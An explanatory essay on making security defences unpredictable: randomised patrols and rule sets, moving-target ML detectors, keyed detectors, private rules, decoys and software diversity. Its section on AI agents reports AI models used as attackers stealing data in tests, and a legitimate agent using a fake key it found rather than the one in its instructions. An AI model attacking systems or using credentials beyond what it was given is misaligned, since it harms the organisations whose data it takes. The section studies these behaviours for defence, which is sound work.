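The odds needn't be equal. Suppose the police can cover two of three roads, and roads A and B lead to much more valuable targets than road C. In an example from the paper, they might cover A and B together 70 per cent of the time, and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent. An attacker who knew this would expect a checkpoint on road A 85 per cent of the time and on road C 30 per cent. ARMOR calculates the odds that leave the police best off once the attacker has responded in the way that is best for them. It also allows for several types of attacker, because the police don't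 know whether they face a smuggler or a terrorist.

Revealing the odds can even help the leader, because it may change what the follower does. Pita and colleagues describe a small game in which the leader gets 2 points if neither player commits in advance, 3 by committing to a single action, and 3.5 by committing to a coin toss between two actions. Similarly, in their model of two checkpoints at the airport, one type of attacker did best by not attacking.

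In the researchers' calculations, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule did better than six units that chose terminals with equal odds. But they scored both schedules with the model's own estimates of costs and benefits, so the result doesn't show how much safer the airport became. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring in weapons by car, though Pita and colleagues acknowledge this was "not a controlled experiment". The Transportation Security Administration later evaluated a successor called GUARDS for possible use at hundreds of airports, according to Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*.

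### Two rule sets and two attacks

Suppose an attack comes in two variants, and defenders have two published sets of rules. In this invented example, set A detects variant 1 with probability 0.9 and variant 2 with probability 0.2. Set B detects variant 1 with probability 0.3 and variant 2 with probability 0.8. The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses the variant that defenders are less likely to detect.

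If every machine runs set A, the attacker will use variant 2, and the defenders will detect only 20 per cent of attacks. If every machine runs set B, the attacker will use variant 1, and the defenders will detect 30 per cent. So with one known set on all machines, the best detection rate they can guarantee is 30 per cent.

Now suppose each machine runs set A with probability *p* and set B otherwise. The chances of detection are:

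- variant 1: 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*
- variant 2: 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

Raising *p* helps against variant 1 but hurts against variant 2, so the guarantee is highest when the two chances are equal. This happens at *p* = 5/12, where both are 0.55. The defenders could publish this value of *p* without helping the attacker, as long as nobody reveals which machine runs which set.

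| Defence | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A on every machine | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Set B on every machine | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Set A on 5/12 of machines at random, set B on the rest | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Both sets on every machine | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last row assumes that the two sets' misses are independent. For variant 1, set A misses 10 per cent of the time and set B misses 70 per cent, so both miss 7 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.7). For variant 2, both miss 16 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2).

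Running both sets is clearly better if the organisation has the capacity. A computer can usually run two sets of rules at once, whereas a police officer can't patrol two roads at once. The harder limit is how many alerts analysts can read. If each set raises ten false alarms a day on a machine and these rarely coincide, running both raises nearly 20, while assigning one set at random raises ten.

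A security operations centre could also randomly choose which alerts to read. If analysts always ignore low-severity alerts, an attacker who has read the public rules can try to set off only those. If analysts instead read a random 5 per cent of them, and an intruder sets off 30, there is a 79 per cent chance that someone will read at least one, though that person still has to recognise it as part of an attack.

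### How the guarantees can fail

The guarantee of 0.55 depends on the attacker not knowing which set a machine runs. If they can find out, they will use variant 2 against set A and variant 1 against set B. The defenders will then detect only about 26 per cent of attacks, fewer than if every machine ran set B.

Partial feedback also helps the attacker. If they try variant 1 on a machine and can tell that it went undetected, the chance that the machine runs set B rises from 58 to 91 per cent, so they should keep using variant 1 there. The airport police largely avoid this problem by making a new random draw for each time slot, and an attacker who chooses the wrong road may not get a second try. A computer, however, may run the same rules for months, and the attacker may be able to try again with almost no effort.

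If the two sets tend to miss the same attacks, the 0.55 chance of detection doesn't change, because each machine runs only one set. The overlap does matter if machines run both. At worst, every attack that gets past the better set for its variant also gets past the other, and the chance of detection falls from 0.93 to 0.9 for variant 1 and from 0.84 to 0.8 for variant 2. Running both is still much better than running either alone, because the second set protects against an attacker who switches variants.

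A third variant could do far more damage if each set detects it only 10 per cent of the time. The attacker will then use that variant, and no random assignment of the sets can guarantee a detection probability above 0.1. Running both sets raises this only to 0.19, even if their misses are independent. Randomising can hide which variants a particular machine is likely to miss, but it doesn't help against a variant that all the available rules are likely to miss.

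### Models that keep changing

Security products that use machine learning can switch between models automatically, an approach called moving target defence. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) explains that this might help because an attack that succeeds once against a model that never changes will succeed repeatedly. The system it describes therefore replaces its pool of models after a certain number of queries. *StratDef* (2022) describes a different system, which chooses among dissimilar models each time it classifies a program.

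Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four moving target defences, including StratDef and an earlier version of Morphence, and some simpler defences on features of Android and Windows programs. When a simulated attacker could repeatedly alter malware and see the verdict, the average evasion rate across all the defences was 69 per cent on the Windows data and 72 and 90 per cent on two sets of Android data. Against most defences, the attacker needed fewer than 150 attempts.

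One of the four systems, MTDeep, uses the same kind of game as ARMOR to choose which model classifies a program. In these tests, it always chose a single model, so the defence never changed. Morphence did change, but Rashid and Such could estimate from the outside how often, and an attacker who knew this could try to finish an attack before the next change. Rashid and Such recommend that changes shouldn't depend only on how heavily people use the system.

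StratDef was less predictable than the other moving defences. On the Windows data and one of the Android sets, an evasion that had worked once against StratDef worked again only about 53 to 65 per cent of the time on average, whereas against the others it always worked again. Someone who tests malware on a private copy of a system like StratDef therefore can't be sure it will get past the target's copy. On the other Android set, though, repeat attempts against StratDef succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time on average.

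The tests also included a simple system that flags a program as malicious if any of its models does, much like running both rule sets in the example. It was among the hardest to evade but raised many more false alarms than most of the others. Rashid and Such recommend combining very different types of model and watching for repeated queries that suggest an attacker is testing the defence.

### Detectors with a secret key

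A detector can follow Kerckhoffs's principle if its method is public but it depends partly on a key that differs between organisations, much as AMIDES's training records do. An attacker who studies a copy of the detector then won't have the target's key.

Keyed IDS (KIDS), introduced in 2010, is a network detector of this kind. It learns what normal traffic looks like by dividing it into words, and the key determines which characters mark the end of a word. An attacker who wants to disguise malicious traffic as normal doesn't know how the detector will divide it. In tests on web traffic, KIDS detected attacks equally well with different keys.

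However, an attacker who could send test traffic to KIDS and learn how it responded needed only a small number of queries to recover the key. This makes it a much weaker secret than the key of a good modern cipher, which should remain secret even if an attacker can test vast numbers of chosen messages.

*Randomized anagram revisited* reports a similar weakness in Anagram, a detector that learns which short sequences normally appear in network traffic. Its randomised version uses a secret mask to decide how to process each packet. An attacker who could interact briefly with the system recovered the mask, and could then evade Anagram more easily than if it had used no randomisation.

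Both attacks require some response from the detector. Keyed detectors are therefore probably better suited to silent alerts than to automatic blocks, and organisations should be able to change their keys quickly. But a detector that learned normal traffic under the old key may have to learn it again under the new one.

### A private layer over the public rules

An organisation can use public rules as a base and add a few of its own, based on things outsiders don't know, as the bank did with its payroll folder.

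Private rules can be useful even if none is very good on its own. If an intruder has got past all the public rules, and five private ones each have an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting the intruder's next action, the chance that at least one will is 67 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured how well private rules work in practice. They may be less reliable than public ones, because fewer people test them, and an organisation may stop maintaining them when the person who wrote them leaves.

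Keeping a rule private also means that nobody else can use it. A sensible compromise is to publish rules that match what an attack must do, since those help an attacker least, and keep private the ones that match details an attacker could easily change. An organisation can still publish a description of the attack so that others can write their own rules for it. Writing separate rules takes more work than copying one, but an attacker can't learn to evade them all by reading any one of them.

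Decoys are easier to share than private rules. A decoy is a fake computer, file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. Defenders can publish the technique, and each can choose where to put their own decoys. As with ARMOR, attackers may know how the defence works without knowing where it will be.

Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, describes a direct test of what this knowledge does for an attacker. Three professionals who imitate attackers for a living tried to explore a working research network and steal from it. They did this four times, about six months apart:

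| What the team knew | Were there decoys? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about decoys | Yes | 83% of attempts to exploit a machine targeted decoys, which were 19% of the machines |
| Decoys were present | Yes | The team became more cautious but couldn't identify the decoys |
| Decoys were present (a false claim) | No | The team spent a lot of time looking for them and labelled real machines as decoys |
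| How the decoys worked, from the product's user guide and marketing material | Yes | The team avoided detection but had to use slower, older methods |

The user guide helped the team avoid detection, as critics of public defences would expect. But avoiding alerts also slowed the team down, which would give real defenders more time to find an intruder in other ways. The study had no control group, and the same three people took part in every round, so they may have learned from earlier ones.

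Ferguson-Walter's larger Tularosa Study put more than 130 professionals on a test network. Everyone who faced decoys triggered a decoy alert before exploiting a real machine. Decoys made up half the machines and attracted 52 per cent of commands, only slightly more than their share. Participants who had heard that there might be deception targeted twice as many decoys on average as those who hadn't. Decoys can apparently still be useful when attackers know they might exist, although these participants had less information than the team with the user guide, and only two days to use it.

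Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90 per cent of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use decoys, despite evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company uses them.

### Do decoys work against AI agents?

The evidence that decoys work against AI attackers is mixed. *Perry* (2025) describes tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a now-old Anthropic model. The model stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of the ten trials with each of three decoy arrangements. Two thefts are too few to say much about how many the decoys prevented. The evidence that decoys wasted the attacker's effort is better, since about 90 per cent of its commands went to them.

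An agent may ignore a decoy if a real weakness is easier to use. In a first exploratory test in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model found a real key that a website had leaked and stole the records without touching any decoy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that placed decoys beside a real weakness and reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent.

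Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been, and compared three defences over 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

| Defence | Thefts | Sessions in which the defence cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented all the thefts, so the fake key could not reduce theft further. The fake key did identify the attacker, which removing the leak alone could not do. These results come from one author, one artificial target and small models. A more capable agent might recognise the fake key or find another way in.

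Ghifiardi also found that legitimate AI agents can trigger decoys, a problem that decoys for human intruders rarely have. One such agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it came across, so the system cut it off. If a company's own agents do this often, use of a decoy will no longer be such a clear sign of an intruder. Ghifiardi recommends limited, easily reversed responses, such as blocking only the agent concerned for 15 minutes.

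### When different products help

Combining different products can close gaps, as it did with Snort and Suricata, but diversity doesn't always help. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) simulated attacks on a network of 2,003 computers and found that diversity could improve security, reduce it or make no difference.

In one simulation, all the computers began with the same operating system. When about half switched to a second system that was twice as likely to have a flaw, the share of applications that the attacker took over rose from 37 to 45 per cent. When about half the computers switched to a browser that was half as likely to have a flaw, the share fell slightly, from 40.8 to 38.9 per cent.

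Chen and colleagues also tried replacing each program with ten independently written versions that were no better or worse than the original. The attacker eventually took over almost the same share of applications, but the damage grew gradually rather than suddenly as the attacker gained more exploits. This agrees with the earlier calculation for random flaws.

More versions helped when the attacker had a limited number of exploits. If a fifth of versions have a flaw and the attacker has two exploits for each program, ten versions bring little benefit, because the attacker can exploit both flawed ones. With more than ten, the attacker can't exploit every flawed version. Security improved faster between 20 and 60 versions than between 60 and 100. The attacker needed fewer exploits when versions shared the same flaws.

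Using ten versions of applications, libraries and operating systems reduced the number of compromised applications by 39 per cent, the study's most favourable figure. However, the researchers assumed in this comparison that each new version was only half as likely to have a flaw, so much of the improvement may have come from quality rather than diversity.

Chen and colleagues studied software flaws rather than gaps in detection rules, and they generated their network artificially. But the quality of each rule set also matters when defenders randomise. If set B in the worked example detected variant 1 only half the time and variant 2 only 10 per cent of the time, set A would be better against both, and giving any machine set B instead would lower the guarantee. Running both sets would still catch a few more attacks than set A alone, but perhaps not enough to justify the extra false alarms.

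### Reviewing exclusions

Organisations can also become less predictable by removing old gaps, such as exclusions that have been in force for years. They could give every exclusion an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody confirms it is still needed.

Staff could check an exclusion by searching stored logs for everything it had hidden in the past month. They might delete it if it had hidden nothing, or limit it to one program's full file path if it had hidden only that program and the program was harmless. The search might also uncover an intruder who had already used the exclusion.

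Regularly reviewing exclusions takes staff time, and mistakes will bring back false alarms, for instance if somebody deletes an exclusion for accounting software that runs only once a quarter. Maintainers of a public repository can do some of the work once for all their users, but they can't see the exclusions each organisation has added itself. No published study appears to have measured how many evasions regular reviews would prevent.

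### Variety for small organisations

A dental practice can't write private rules, change keys or compare two security products, and it may not have anyone to read the alerts. If only large companies can vary their defences, attackers may concentrate on the small organisations that still use standard settings.

Some measures need very little work. Ferguson-Walter thinks full honeypots, realistic fake systems that let defenders study an attacker, are too expensive for many networks, but that any network can easily use simple decoys. Britain's NCSC also considers digital tripwires and fake credentials suitable for organisations of all types, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*. A practice might plant a fake password file and pay a security company to respond if anyone uses it. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* warns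 that decoys can create a false sense of security, so the practice would still need basic protections.

Vendors could also vary the defences from customer to customer. In the worked example, a vendor with 12,000 customers could randomly give set A to 5,000 and set B to the other 7,000. The customers wouldn't have to do anything. An attacker who bought the product could study both sets without learning which one a particular customer had. The vendor could change the assignments regularly and create different decoys for each customer.

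The vendor would have to test every combination it shipped, because an error in any of them could crash customers' computers. Support staff would also need to know which version each customer had, and an attacker who broke into the vendor's records could learn every assignment. Customers might also object if set B missed an attack that set A would have detected. The victim would want to know why it had received set B, and its insurer might not accept random assignment as a reason.
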